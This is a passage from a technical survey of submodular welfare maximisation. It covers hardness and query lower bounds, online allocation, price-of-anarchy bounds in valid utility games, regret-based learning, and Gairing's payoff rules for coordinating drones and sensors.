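To prove this, take one agent and fix the others' actions. Let gₐ be the value action a adds to them. Independent inclusion gives the agent a random set of its own actions, which by submodularity adds no more than the sum of their separate gains. Its expected gain is therefore at most Σ yₐgₐ, which is exactly the expected gain from a single draw. Switching the agents one at a time from independent inclusion to a single draw thus never lowers the expected value, and can raise it. For example, if an agent has two actions that both cover x, each with probability 1/2, independent inclusion covers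 x with probability 3/4, while a single draw always covers it.

Qiu and Singla (2022) proved a more general result in *Submodular Dominance and Applications*. A random set of actions has submodular dominance if, for every submodular function, its expected value is at least that of a set that includes each action independently with its original probability. This holds whenever the presence of one action makes the others less likely, in the sense that any monotone function of the other actions has an expected value no higher when that action is present than when it is absent. A single draw from a menu satisfies this condition because choosing one action excludes the rest, and the condition still holds when independent agents each make such a draw. The proof replaces the actions' joint randomness with independent randomness, one action at a time. An action adds the most value when few others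 are present, which is when the condition makes it more likely to appear, so making it independent cannot raise the expected value.

A weaker form of negative dependence isn't enough. One of Qiu and Singla's examples can be applied to the couriers with two parcels. Suppose there are four couriers, and either one or three of them, chosen at random, turn up, with probability 1/2 each. Each courier then turns up half the time, and no group is more likely to come together, or to stay away together, than if they decided independently. Yet they deliver 1.5 parcels on average, while independent couriers who each turn up half the time would deliver 1.625.

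If the group must instead pick exactly k actions from one list, separate draws could pick the same action twice. Pivotal sampling avoids this by taking two actions at a time and shifting probability between them until one is certain to be picked or certain to be left out. *Dimension-Free Correlated Sampling for the Hypersimplex* (2025) notes that a version of pivotal sampling that works along a tree also has submodular dominance. Neither kind of draw uses f, so the agents can carry out the final step without evaluating welfare again.

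An algorithm that can evaluate f can do the last step without randomness. If the other agents' distributions stay fixed, the expected welfare is a weighted average over one agent's actions, so at least one action does as well as the average. The algorithm can go through the agents in turn and fix such an action for each. In the example of k agents and k equal elements, choosing the best action each time raises coverage from about 63% to 100%, because each agent avoids the elements that earlier agents have chosen.

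### Why the welfare problem is no easier

Feige's limit applies to agents with menus, but not directly to the welfare problem, where f is a sum of separate valuations and every item has the same list of possible owners. Khot, Lipton, Markakis and Mehta proved in 2008 that guaranteeing more than 1−1/e is NP-hard despite this structure, even if all bidders have the same coverage valuation.

*Online submodular welfare maximization* (Kapralov, Post and Vondrák, 2012) gives a shorter proof for bidders with different valuations. It starts from Feige's instances, whose sets fall into k groups of n sets each. If the underlying formula is satisfiable, some choice of one set from each group covers the universe without overlap. In the other case, any ℓ sets cover at most about 1 − (1 − 1/k)^ℓ of the universe, for ℓ up to any fixed multiple of k.

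The construction has n bidders and one item for each of the kn sets. Within each group, the set that an item represents shifts by one place from each bidder to the next, so an item that represents set 5 to the first bidder represents set 6 to the second and set 7 to the third. Every bidder wants the same k sets, but the shifts make these different items for different bidders. If the formula is satisfiable, all the bidders can therefore cover the whole universe at once. If it is not, the best division gives each bidder k items, because coverage has diminishing returns, and each bidder covers only about 1 − 1/e of the universe. An algorithm with a better guarantee would therefore reveal whether the formula is satisfiable.

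Another limit, which does not depend on P ≠ NP, applies to algorithms that can learn about a valuation only by asking what a given bundle is worth (a value query). Mirrokni, Schapira and Vondrák (2007), in *Tight Information-Theoretic Lower Bounds for Welfare Maximization in Combinatorial Auctions*, proved that such algorithms need exponentially many queries to exceed 1−1/e, however much computing power they have.

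Suppose we secretly divide a large number of items into two halves and give two bidders the same valuation. The elements to be covered are the pairs made of one item from each half, and an item covers the pairs it belongs to. Either half covers every pair, so giving one half to each bidder gives both of them full value. In an alternative valuation, the elements are all pairs of items, whichever half they come from. Any half of the items then covers about 3/4 of the pairs, and no division gives both bidders more than about 3/4 of the full value.

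An algorithm queries bundles without access to the secret halves, so each bundle almost certainly contains nearly the same share of both. If it contains a share s of each half, its value is 1 − (1 − s)² under either valuation. Small differences between the shares would still distinguish the two valuations, so Mirrokni and colleagues altered the functions slightly so that they agree exactly whenever the shares are close. With fewer than exponentially many queries, the algorithm almost certainly never finds a bundle on which they differ. For k bidders and k secret parts, the same argument gives a limit of 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is also the guarantee for greedy choice of k actions from a single list. The altered functions are no longer exactly coverage functions, so for coverage valuations the limit comes from the NP-hardness proof.

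### Items that arrive one at a time

Continuous greedy needs all the menus before it starts, while the locally greedy method needs only the items that have already arrived. This difference matters in online advertising, where each search creates a slot that must go to an advertiser immediately. An algorithm is called online if it decides about each item on arrival, without knowing the later ones.

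Kapralov and colleagues proved that if items can arrive in the worst possible order, no fast online algorithm guarantees more than 1/2 for coverage valuations, so greedy choice is optimal. For a time 1−1/e had seemed possible here too, as Karp, Vazirani and Vazirani had achieved it in 1990 with a randomised algorithm for bidders who each want just one item from a list of acceptable ones.

Their construction takes one of the hard welfare instances above, with k items per bidder, and makes t copies of every bidder. The full set of items arrives again in each of t stages. After each stage, one random copy of every bidder drops out, and all later items are worthless to it. The best plan in hindsight gives each stage's items to the copies about to drop out. If the formula is satisfiable, every copy then covers the whole universe.

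The online algorithm has no information about which copies will drop out next, so a copy that will drop out after stage j receives on average 1/t of the items in the first stage, 1/(t − 1) in the second, and so on. By the time it leaves, it has at most k · ln(t/(t − j)) items on average. If the formula is of the other kind, ℓ items cover at most about 1 − e^(−ℓ/k) of the universe, so the copy covers at most about j/t of it, a bound that averages about 1/2 over all stages.

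An online algorithm with a better guarantee would therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula. Since the construction uses randomness, this would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP (NP = RP), which most computer scientists also believe to be impossible. The bound is 1/2 because the algorithm can't solve the instance well within a stage and also doesn't know who will still be there for the next one.

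Greedy choice does better if the items don't arrive in an adversarial order. Kapralov and colleagues proved that it guarantees 1−1/e when the items are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, even one the algorithm doesn't know. On average, each of the m arriving items closes at least 1/m of the gap to the optimum, so the calculation for a single list still applies. They also showed that no fast algorithm improves on this guarantee unless NP = RP.

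The one-draw lemma helps in a related problem where each item randomly takes one of several values, with known probabilities. The algorithm sees the items one by one in adversarial order and must accept or reject each immediately. The benchmark is the expected welfare of someone who sees all the outcomes in advance. Submodular dominance applies because an item takes only one of its possible values, just as an agent takes only one of its actions. Qiu and Singla used this to raise the best known guarantee for accepting up to k items, when k is large, from about 23% to 1−1/e (about 63%). Under a general matroid constraint, they raised it from about 14% to 20%.

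### Asking bidders about prices

The query limit of 1−1/e applies to value queries. In a demand query, the auctioneer names a price for each item, and the bidder replies with the bundle it would most like to buy at those prices. Dobzinski and Schapira found a method that guarantees 1−1/e with demand queries, and *The Submodular Welfare Problem with Demand Queries* (Feige and Vondrák, 2010) improved the ratio to 1−1/e+ε for a small fixed ε. This doesn't contradict the lower bounds, because finding a bidder's favourite bundle can be hard. On the instances where value queries can't beat 1−1/e, answering one demand query would take exponentially many value queries.

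Methods of this kind let the auctioneer give a bidder fractions of several bundles, as long as the fractions of bundles containing any one item sum to at most 1, and so do the fractions given to any one bidder. The best fractional division is the solution of a linear programme with a variable for every pair of a bidder and a bundle. The programme has exponentially many variables, but demand queries are enough to solve it. A randomised rule then turns the fractional division into a division of whole items, losing as little welfare as possible.

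Demand queries make a much larger difference once valuations are no longer submodular. A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values, a weaker condition than diminishing returns. Feige (2005) showed how to round the fractional division so that it keeps at least 1/2 of its value for all subadditive valuations. For valuations that are the maximum of several additive valuations, he obtained 1−1/e. Mirrokni and colleagues proved that with value queries alone, no algorithm using fewer than exponentially many queries guarantees much more than 1/√m even for this second class, where m is the number of items. For 10,000 items, 1/√m is 1%. In their construction, each of √m bidders has one secret favourite bundle of √m items, and value queries almost never reveal it.

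### Later improvements

For a function of curvature c, continuous greedy guarantees (1 − e^(−c))/c of the optimum. *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm for Submodular Maximization Subject to a Matroid Constraint* (2012) credits this result to Vondrák. It extends the single-list ratio to separate menus, where at c = 1/2 continuous greedy guarantees about 79%, compared with 67% for greedy choice.

Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward later raised the ratio to 1 − c/e, or about 82% for c = 1/2, up to an arbitrarily small loss. They split the welfare function into two parts. One part credits each action with the fixed amount that it would still add if the group had taken every other action on the list. These amounts simply add up, so this part has no diminishing returns. What remains is still monotone and submodular. Their algorithm secures the optimal choice's full value on the additive part and 1−1/e of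 its value on the remainder. The additive part makes up at least 1 − c of the optimum, so the total is at least

(1 − 1/e) + (1 − c)/e = 1 − c/e.

Vondrák had proved that (1 − e^(−c))/c is the best possible ratio, but under a weaker condition that limits overlap only with the optimal choice, so the two results are compatible.

Speed was a more practical problem, given the 656 billion evaluations for three bidders and ten items. *Towards Nearly-linear Time Algorithms for Submodular Maximization with a Matroid Constraint* (2018) reduces the work by committing to some actions at the start and running continuous greedy only on the rest. It guarantees 1−1/e minus a small error, with constant probability. *A Tight Combinatorial Algorithm* introduced another approach, which exchanges actions to improve an altered version of the welfare function. This reaches 1−1/e without any probabilities to round.

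Sampling also made the algorithm random for general submodular functions, and for years it was unclear whether this was necessary. The best known deterministic algorithm guaranteed only 0.5008, barely more than greedy choice. Buchbinder and Feldman (2024), in *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization*, showed that randomness is unnecessary by giving a deterministic algorithm that guarantees 1−1/e−ε for any ε > 0. It also makes exchanges according to an altered objective. For r agents with n actions in total, it needs about nr evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on ε. A randomised version needs only about n + r√n. For a thousand agents with a thousand actions each, the first expression is a billion and the second is two million.

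The guarantees are weaker if an extra action can lower welfare, as when two drones get in each other's way. *A Deterministic 0.401-Approximation for Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid Constraints* (2026) gives a deterministic algorithm that guarantees at least 0.401 of the optimal value.

All these algorithms can evaluate the welfare of any joint choice before anyone acts. Pokhriyal and colleagues study an auctioneer who learns the valuations only by dividing the items each round and observing a noisy total. Their algorithm first experiments and then commits to one division. Over T rounds, its cumulative shortfall against 1−1/e of the optimum grows roughly as T^(2/3), so the average shortfall per round tends to zero. The constants are very large because the experiments imitate continuous greedy, which uses (MN)⁸ evaluations. For two bidders and two items, the bound becomes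 smaller than the number of rounds only after about 26 million rounds, even ignoring its logarithmic and remaining constant factors. In that case, the auctioneer could instead try each of the four ways to hand out both items many times.

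## What self-interested agents achieve, from 2002

A planner can run greedy selection or the continuous method for everyone, but rival firms choose their own sites. In *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies, with Applications to Facility Location, Traffic Routing*, Vetta (2002) studied such self-interested agents and proved that every Nash equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare if the payoffs satisfy two conditions. Locally greedy choice guarantees the same fraction, and the two proofs are nearly identical.

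### Two conditions on payoffs

Write S for a joint choice, S₋ᵢ for the actions of everyone except agent i, and vᵢ(S) for agent i's payoff. In a valid utility game, the welfare function f is monotone submodular, and every joint choice S satisfies

Σ vᵢ(S) ≤ f(S), and

vᵢ(S) ≥ f(S) − f(S₋ᵢ) for every agent i.

Under the first line, which Fujii calls the total utility condition, the agents together earn no more than the welfare they create. Under the second, the marginal contribution condition, each agent earns at least its own marginal gain. In a coverage problem, that gain is the weight of the elements that only that agent covers.

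Three common payoff rules meet both conditions in coverage problems. Under all three, an agent receives the full weight of any element that it alone covers. The rules differ only when several agents cover the same element. Equal sharing splits the weight evenly among them. A priority rule gives all of it to the highest-ranked agent among them. Marginal-gain payoffs give them nothing, because the element would stay covered if any one of them withdrew. Under each rule, the payoffs for an element never add up to more than its weight, so total payoffs never exceed welfare.

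Marginal-gain payoffs also qualify when f is any monotone submodular function with f(∅) = 0. If the agents join one at a time, in any order, submodularity implies that each adds at least as much to f as it would if it joined last. These gains sum to f(S), so the marginal-gain payoffs sum to at most f(S).

Competitive facility location, one of Vetta's applications, can produce such payoffs through prices. If rival firms own the two sites, and the customer is worth 5 when the near site serves her and 3 when the far one does, the far firm can offer her a benefit of at most 3. The near firm wins her by matching that offer and keeps the remaining 2, its marginal gain. The firms earn 2 out of a welfare of 5, and the customer keeps the other 3.

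Without the marginal contribution condition, there is no guarantee. If agents' payoffs are zero whatever they do, every joint choice is an equilibrium, including the worst one. The total utility condition prevents a different failure. Suppose that n agents can each cover any one of n elements of weight 1, and that each agent's payoff is the number of agents on its element. If they all choose the same element, each gets n and would get only 1 by switching, so this is an equilibrium. Its welfare is 1, out of a possible n.

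### Half the optimum at every equilibrium

Let S be a Nash equilibrium and O an optimal joint choice, in which agent i takes action oᵢ. Then

f(S) ≥ Σ vᵢ(S)
≥ Σ vᵢ(S₋ᵢ ∪ {oᵢ})
≥ Σ [f(S₋ᵢ ∪ {oᵢ}) − f(S₋ᵢ)]
≥ Σ [f(S ∪ {o₁, …, oᵢ}) − f(S ∪ {o₁, …, oᵢ₋₁})]
= f(S ∪ O) − f(S)
≥ f(O) − f(S).

The lines hold for the following reasons:

1. The total utility condition gives the first line.
2. S is an equilibrium, so no agent would earn more by moving alone to its optimal action.
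3. The marginal contribution condition, applied after agent i's move, gives a lower limit on what the agent would earn.
4. By submodularity, oᵢ adds at least as much to S₋ᵢ as to the larger set that contains all of S and the earlier optimal actions.
5. Consecutive terms of the sum cancel.
6. Since f is monotone, S ∪ O is worth at least as much as O.

Moving f(S) to the left gives 2f(S) ≥ f(O), so the price of anarchy is at least 1/2.

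The running example attains this bound under marginal-gain payoffs. At its bad equilibrium, "A on x, B on z", every line of the proof equals 1, which is half the optimum.

Under a priority rule that ranks the agents the same way for every element, the equilibria are exactly the possible outcomes of locally greedy choice in that order. The top agent's payoff doesn't depend on the others, so at an equilibrium it takes the action with the largest value. The next agent's payoff is the value it adds to the top agent's choice, so it maximises that, and so on down the ranking. The 1978 guarantee for locally greedy choice is therefore a special case of Vetta's theorem.

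### How good the best equilibrium can be

In a basic utility game, each agent's payoff equals its marginal gain, f(S) − f(S₋ᵢ). An agent's own choice doesn't affect S₋ᵢ, so when it switches actions, its payoff changes by exactly as much as welfare does. This property makes welfare what game theorists call a potential function.

No agent can gain by leaving an optimal joint choice, since its gain would increase welfare beyond the optimum. Every optimum is therefore an equilibrium, and the price of stability is 1. Agents who take turns making profitable moves eventually reach an equilibrium, because each move raises welfare and there are only finitely many joint choices. This equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare, but it may not be optimal, since agents who start at "A on x, B on z" never leave it.

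Marden and Wierman's *Distributed Welfare Games with Applications to Sensor Coverage* discusses marginal-gain payoffs as a way to program independent sensors. The sensors need no central controller, but each must be able to compute its own contribution. A simpler rule pays each of the n agents 1/n of total welfare. An agent's payoff changes by 1/n of the change in welfare, so the equilibria are the same as under marginal-gain payoffs and the 1/2 bound still holds. This rule can pay an agent less than its marginal gain, so Vetta's conditions are sufficient for the bound but not necessary. But it requires each sensor to know what all the others are doing.

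In general valid utility games, even the best equilibrium can have welfare close to half the optimum. This happens in the running example when x is worth 1.01 and A has priority over B. A then earns 1.01 on x and 1 on y whatever B does, so A chooses x, and every equilibrium has welfare 1.01 out of a possible 2.01, the same as greedy choice with A first. With marginal-gain payoffs, the optimum would be an equilibrium here, because A would earn nothing by joining B on x.

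Equal sharing can have the same effect through crowding. Suppose n agents can each cover any one element, and one element is worth slightly more than n while the others are worth 1 each. Each agent earns more than 1 on the valuable element even when all n share it, so they all choose it. The group gets about n out of a possible 2n − 1, which is 67% for two agents, 53% for ten and close to 50% for large groups. Marden and Wierman's bound for identical sensors is also n/(2n − 1) when the sensors never miss, so this example is the worst case for that setting.

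Typical outcomes can be much better than the worst-case bound. Marden and Wierman simulated 100 sensors, each of which could watch one of 25 sectors and detected an event there with probability 1/4. Under equal sharing, a simple learning rule led the sensors to an equilibrium with roughly 90% of the optimal welfare. Later researchers designed other payoff rules to raise the worst-case bound.

### Games without a stable joint choice

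Some valid utility games have no equilibrium in which every agent plays a fixed action. In one example, four cells, each worth 1, form a square. Agent A covers one of the two rows and agent B covers one of the two columns, so they always share one cell and cover three in total. A has priority on the top-left and bottom-right cells, and B has priority on the other two. The agent with priority on the shared cell earns 2, and the other earns 1. The agent earning 1 can always earn 2 by switching its row or column, because this moves the shared cell to one where it has priority. The other agent then has the same reason to switch, so the switching never ends.

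Vetta's bound also covers mixed equilibria, in which agents choose at random and independently. Every finite game has one. In the square, each agent tosses a fair coin and earns 1.5 on average. But real agents may not find such an equilibrium, or have a reason to stick to its exact probabilities. In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2015, first version 2009), Roughgarden explained why the bound doesn't require them to do either.

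The proof of the bound uses the equilibrium assumption only once, in its second line. The remaining steps hold for any joint choices S and O, and together they give

Σ vᵢ(S₋ᵢ ∪ {oᵢ}) ≥ f(O) − f(S).

Roughgarden calls a game (λ, μ)-smooth if, for every S and O, this inequality holds with λf(O) − μf(S) on the right. Combined with the total utility condition, smoothness implies f(S) ≥ λf(O) − μf(S) at any equilibrium, so the price of anarchy is at least λ/(1 + μ). Valid utility games have λ = μ = 1, so their price of anarchy is at least 1/2.

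Since the inequality holds for every S, it also holds on average when S is random, even if the agents' choices are correlated. Take a distribution over joint choices that no agent can improve on by always playing one fixed action. This is a coarse correlated equilibrium. In particular, no agent would gain on average by always playing its optimal action oᵢ. Therefore

E[f(S)] ≥ Σ E[vᵢ(S)] ≥ Σ E[vᵢ(S₋ᵢ ∪ {oᵢ})] ≥ f(O) − E[f(S)],

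and expected welfare is at least half the optimum. The middle step works because oᵢ is the same action for every draw of S. An argument that compared S with a different alternative for each draw would not extend in this way.

Some other bounds don't extend to correlated or even independent random play. When drivers choose among parallel roads whose delays grow linearly with traffic, the total delay at an equilibrium of fixed choices is at most 4/3 of the minimum, but it can be higher at a mixed equilibrium. In valid utility games, random play doesn't weaken the guarantee, because welfare at an equilibrium of fixed choices can already be as low as 1/2 of the optimum.

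The guarantee also weakens only gradually if agents' choices are slightly suboptimal. Roughgarden showed that if each agent earns at least a fraction 1 − ε of what its best fixed action would earn, expected welfare is at least (1 − ε)/(2 − ε) of the optimum. For ε = 10%, this is about 47%.

Smoothness also applies to a decentralised version of the welfare problem. An auctioneer sells each item separately to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. The bidders have submodular valuations, and their bids on the items in any bundle may not add up to more than the bundle is worth to them. Christodoulou and colleagues proved that every equilibrium has at least half the optimal welfare, and Roughgarden recast their proof as a smoothness argument. The argument compares a bidder's actual bids with one alternative, in which the bidder takes the items it would receive in the optimal allocation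 one by one and bids on each the value it adds to the earlier ones. Nobody has to compute a good allocation centrally, but the guarantee is lower than the 1−1/e of continuous greedy.

### Agents who learn from experience

Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, assumed that agents learn by playing the same game many times, rather than that they reach an equilibrium. An agent's average regret is how much better it would have done per round by always playing the single action that was best in hindsight. Blum and colleagues proved that if every agent's average regret tends to zero, average welfare in a valid utility game is at least half the optimum, up to an error that also tends to zero.

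The smoothness inequality gives an explicit version. Let Rᵢ be agent i's average regret after some number of rounds. Applying the inequality in every round and averaging gives

average welfare ≥ ½ (f(O) − Σ Rᵢ).

Ten agents with zero regret are guaranteed 50% of the optimal welfare. If each has an average regret of 1% of the optimal welfare, the guarantee falls to 45%.

One simple way for an agent to reduce its regret is to keep a weight for every action, lower the weights of actions that would have given it low utility in the last round, and choose at random in proportion to the weights. The agent needs to know the utility each of its own actions would have given it, but not the other agents' utilities. With standard methods, average regret over T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

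Agents can have low regret even if their choices never settle down. In the square with rows and columns, the two agents can take turns switching forever and pass through all four joint choices equally often. Each earns 1.5 on average, the same as a fixed row or column would have earned, so neither has any regret. Whenever every agent's average regret tends to zero, the long-run frequencies of the joint choices approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

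The 1/2 bound holds even when some agents behave arbitrarily instead of learning. Blum and colleagues call these agents Byzantine, a computer science term for components that may fail in any way, including maliciously. The proof still works if the arbitrary agents' actions count as part of the welfare already present, because those agents can make it pointless for a learning agent to cover an element only by covering it themselves. Once regret has vanished, average welfare is therefore still at least half of f(O), where O is the best joint choice of the learning agents alone. In some other kinds of game, such agents can make the outcome arbitrarily bad.

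Agents who respond only to the current situation have no such guarantee. In a model that Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta studied in 2005, agents move one at a time, and each takes the best action against the others' current actions. Play may never settle, but it eventually stays within some set of joint choices. They measured average welfare within the worst such set. According to Blum and colleagues, the 2005 results imply that for n agents in valid utility games, the worst ratio of this average to the optimum lies between 1/(n + 1) and 1/n.

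This effect occurs in a small contest where each of n agents either covers a private element worth 1 or competes for a common element worth 1.01. Each contestant names a number, and the sum of the numbers determines which contestant receives the full 1.01. Any contestant can make itself the winner by changing only its own number. The payoffs satisfy both of Vetta's conditions because the common element's full weight goes to one contestant and a lone contestant always wins.

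On its turn, any agent can earn 1.01 by entering the contest or changing its number, which is more than the 1 from its private element. All the agents therefore end up in the contest and keep changing their numbers. Welfare stays at 1.01, although it could be n + 0.01 if only one agent entered. Each agent earns about 1/n per round on average, but could have earned 1 per round by staying out. An agent that tracked its regret would notice this and leave.

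Agents in a basic utility game can't cycle if they move one at a time, because each profitable move raises welfare. But they can if they move simultaneously. Suppose n agents with marginal-gain payoffs can each cover any one of n equal elements, and all respond at once to the previous round. If they start on the same element, they may all move to the same free one. They can repeat this forever, covering only 1/n of the universe each round. Their regret doesn't vanish, because an agent that stayed on one element would usually have been the only one covering it.

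### The 2026 objections

Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) criticise this style of analysis in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*. They argue that the worst equilibria are often ones that learning agents would never reach, and that coarse correlated equilibria include behaviour that no sensible agent would adopt. Most of their theorems concern congestion games, in which agents choose resources such as roads and try to minimise a cost that rises as more agents use the same resource. Those theorems therefore don't apply directly to agents who maximise coverage.

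One of their examples has three agents, each of whom chooses between a bundle of two resources and a bundle of three. For each resource it uses, an agent incurs a cost equal to the number of agents using that resource. If all three take the larger bundles, each has a cost of 5, and an agent who switched alone would still have a cost of 5, so this is an equilibrium with a total cost of 15. If they all take the smaller bundles, each has a cost of 2 and the total is 6. The ratio of 15 to 6 is the worst possible for games of this type. But if one agent takes the smaller bundle with some small probability q, the larger bundle costs each of the others 2q more than the smaller one, so they benefit from switching too. Piliouras and colleagues prove that agents who gradually adjust towards lower costs move away from the bad equilibrium.

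The running example behaves the same way under marginal-gain payoffs, although the theorem doesn't cover it. Expected welfare is 1 plus the product of the probabilities that A covers y and that B covers x. At the bad equilibrium, both probabilities are zero, and neither agent gains by raising its own alone. Once both are positive, each agent gains by raising its own further, so gradual learners who start with both positive move towards the optimum.

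Vetta's proof helps explain the similarity. If an equilibrium has exactly half the optimal welfare f(O), every inequality in the proof must be an equality. Each agent would then earn exactly as much by switching to its optimal action while the others stay put, so it has no incentive to stay. More generally, if the agents' losses from these individual switches add up to m, the equilibrium's welfare is at least half of f(O) + m.

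Some bad equilibria are still stable, even in basic utility games. If x is now worth 1.1, y 1 and z 0.1, then "A on x, B on z" has a welfare of 1.2 out of a possible 2.1, or 57%, and each agent strictly prefers to stay. A stays as long as B covers x with probability below 1/11, and B stays as long as A covers y with probability below 1/11. Learning agents who start close enough to this equilibrium remain there. This range of probabilities shrinks to nothing as the welfare ratio in this family of examples approaches 1/2. Piliouras and colleagues make a similar point about slightly altered congestion games.

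Under other payoff rules, the objection fails completely for some games. When A has priority and x is worth 1.01, A earns more on x whatever B does, so any reasonable learning process leads to an outcome with barely more than half the optimal welfare. The crowd under equal sharing is just as stable. The worst case is therefore a realistic prediction for some valid utility games, even when agents learn.

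Piliouras and colleagues prove that mixed equilibria in potential games are unstable, apart from degenerate cases. This applies to basic utility games, which all have a potential function. Suppose that two agents can each cover x or y, both worth 1, and that each tosses a fair coin. This is an equilibrium with an expected welfare of 1.5 out of 2. If A begins to favour x slightly, B does better on y, which in turn makes x better for A, and the two keep shifting until they cover both elements. This happens because expected welfare is linear in each agent's own probabilities, so it curves only when several agents change theirs together. If it curves downwards in one such direction, it must curve upwards in another. The theorem doesn't extend to all valid utility games, since some, such as the game with rows and columns, have no potential function.

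Their result on coarse correlated equilibria explicitly includes a basic utility game. Two agents each choose one of two large elements, worth 1 each, and each may also cover a small private element worth ε, where ε is less than 1/2. Leaving out the small element is a dominated action, meaning that another action gives the agent more utility whatever the other agent does. Suppose both agents always leave it out and swap large elements each round, so that they never cover the same one. Each then gets 1 in every round. An agent that instead always covered the same large element together with its small one would collide with the other agent half the time, and would get only 1/2 + ε on average. This is less than 1, so the alternating pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium in which both agents play dominated actions in every round.

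The example is consistent with the welfare bound. The agents get 2 out of a possible 2 + 2ε, which is always more than two-thirds, and the proof of the 1/2 bound doesn't assume that agents avoid dominated actions. But the example shows that low regret alone is a weak description of rational behaviour. Piliouras and colleagues construct learning methods that follow this pattern and have low regret against any opponent, but they chose the methods for this purpose. Each agent follows a prearranged schedule and switches to a standard learning method only if its payoffs differ from those expected under the schedule.

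A stricter standard, no swap regret, rules out such play. It requires that an agent couldn't have earned more by replacing one of its actions with another every time it played that action. In the example, an agent would gain ε per round by adding the small element each time. Even this standard doesn't make behaviour predictable in general. Piliouras and colleagues give a six-agent game in which play is chaotic even though the agents' average swap regret tends to zero, but it isn't a utility game.

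Their remaining criticism is that the price of anarchy depends on the choice of zero point. In congestion games, subtracting the same amount from every cost leaves the agents' incentives unchanged but can make the ratio of worst to best total cost arbitrarily large. Utility games are also sensitive to the zero point, although the 1/2 bound limits the effect. For example, adding an element worth 8 that a satellite already covers to the original running example makes the bad equilibrium worth 9 out of 10 instead of 1 out of 2. The ratio rises from 50% to 90% even though the agents face the same choice and coordinate no better.

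## Designing payoffs so that equilibria reach 1-1/e, 2009 to 2021

An engineer can choose the payoff that each drone in a team is programmed to maximise, which isn't possible with rival firms. With well-chosen payoffs, every equilibrium achieves at least 1−1/e of the optimal coverage, up from the 1/2 that Vetta's conditions guarantee. By Feige's theorem, no fast algorithm can guarantee more, even one that controls all the agents.

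In most work on this problem, each of the j agents covering an element of weight v receives v·f(j) for it, and an agent's payoff is the sum of what it receives for the elements in its action. Ramaswamy and colleagues call f a distribution rule. From here on, f stands for this rule and W for welfare. An agent needs to know only which elements it can cover and how many others cover them. The designer fixes f in advance, knowing the maximum number of agents but not their menus or the weights.

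| Agents on the element | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Marginal gain | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gairing's rule for ten agents | 1 | 0.418 | 0.254 | 0.180 | 0.139 | 0.065 |

Equal sharing sets f(j) = 1/j, and marginal-gain payoffs set f(1) = 1 and f(j) = 0 for every larger j. The computer scientist Martin Gairing published the third rule in 2009. It gives two agents on the same element a combined 84% of its weight, and ten agents a combined 65%. Nobody receives the rest, which would matter to firms but not to drones, because drones don't spend their payoffs.

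### From a rule to its price of anarchy

Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in *Distributed Resource Allocation through Utility Design*, proved a formula that covers all three rules. If f(1) = 1 and f is never negative, the price of anarchy over all coverage games with at most n agents is exactly 1/(1 + χ), where χ is the largest of the numbers

(j + 1)·f(j + 1) − 1,  j·f(j) − f(j + 1),  and  j·f(j + 1)

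for j from 1 to n − 1.

If f never rises as more agents join, no equilibrium does worse than this, and the proof is short. Let S be an equilibrium and O an optimal joint choice, and take an element of weight v that j agents cover in S.

1. In S, these agents together receive v·j·f(j) for the element.
2. Now let each agent in turn switch alone to its optimal action. If O covers the element, at least one of the switching agents receives v·f(j + 1) or more for it, because that agent either joins the j agents already there or was one of them.
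3. No agent gains by switching. Over all elements, the amounts in step 1 therefore add up to at least the amounts in step 2.
4. An element that only O covers has j = 0 and adds v to step 2. For an element that both S and O cover, the amount in step 1 exceeds the amount in step 2 by at most χv. (If all n agents are on it in S, the switching agent was already there and receives v·f(n), so the excess is at most v·(n − 1)·f(n).) An element that only S covers adds at most (1 + χ)v to step 1.
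5. The elements that only O covers therefore weigh at most χ times the elements that both cover, plus 1 + χ times the elements that only S covers. Adding the elements that both cover to each side gives W(O) ≤ (1 + χ)·W(S).

For equal sharing, (j + 1)·f(j + 1) − 1 is 0, and the other two expressions both equal j/(j + 1). Their largest value is (n − 1)/n, so the price of anarchy is n/(2n − 1), which falls toward 1/2 as the group grows. For marginal-gain payoffs, the largest value is f(1) − f(2) = 1, so the price of anarchy is 1/2 for any group of two or more.

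### Gairing's rule

The best rule has the smallest possible χ. Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, finds it by making j·f(j) − f(j + 1) equal to χ for every j, and also (n − 1)·f(n) equal to χ. The first condition determines the payoffs one after another:

f(2) = 1 − χ, f(3) = 2 − 3χ, f(4) = 6 − 10χ, and in general
f(j + 1) = j!·[1 − χ·(1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/j!)].

Setting (n − 1)·f(n) = χ then determines χ. With t = 1/[(n − 1)·(n − 1)!], the rule is

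f(j) = (j − 1)! · (t + Σᵢ₌ⱼⁿ⁻¹ 1/i!) / (t + Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ⁻¹ 1/i!),

and its price of anarchy is 1 − 1/(t + Σᵢ₌₀ⁿ⁻¹ 1/i!). This is 66.7% for two agents, where the rule is the same as equal sharing, 63.6% for three and 63.2% for ten.

A designer who doesn't know how many agents there will be needs one rule for every n. If χ is below 1/(e − 1), or about 0.582, the bracket in the general formula stays above a positive constant, and the factor j! makes the payoffs explode. Agents would then flock to crowded elements. At χ = 1/(e − 1) the bracket shrinks just fast enough, and 1/(1 + χ) is exactly 1−1/e. The payoffs become

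f(j) = (j − 1)! · (e − Σᵢ₌₀ʲ⁻¹ 1/i!) / (e − 1).

In the running example, any rule with f(2) above zero removes the bad equilibrium. When A is on x and B is on the worthless z, B earns f(2) by joining A. A then earns only f(2) on x, so it moves to y, where it earns 1.

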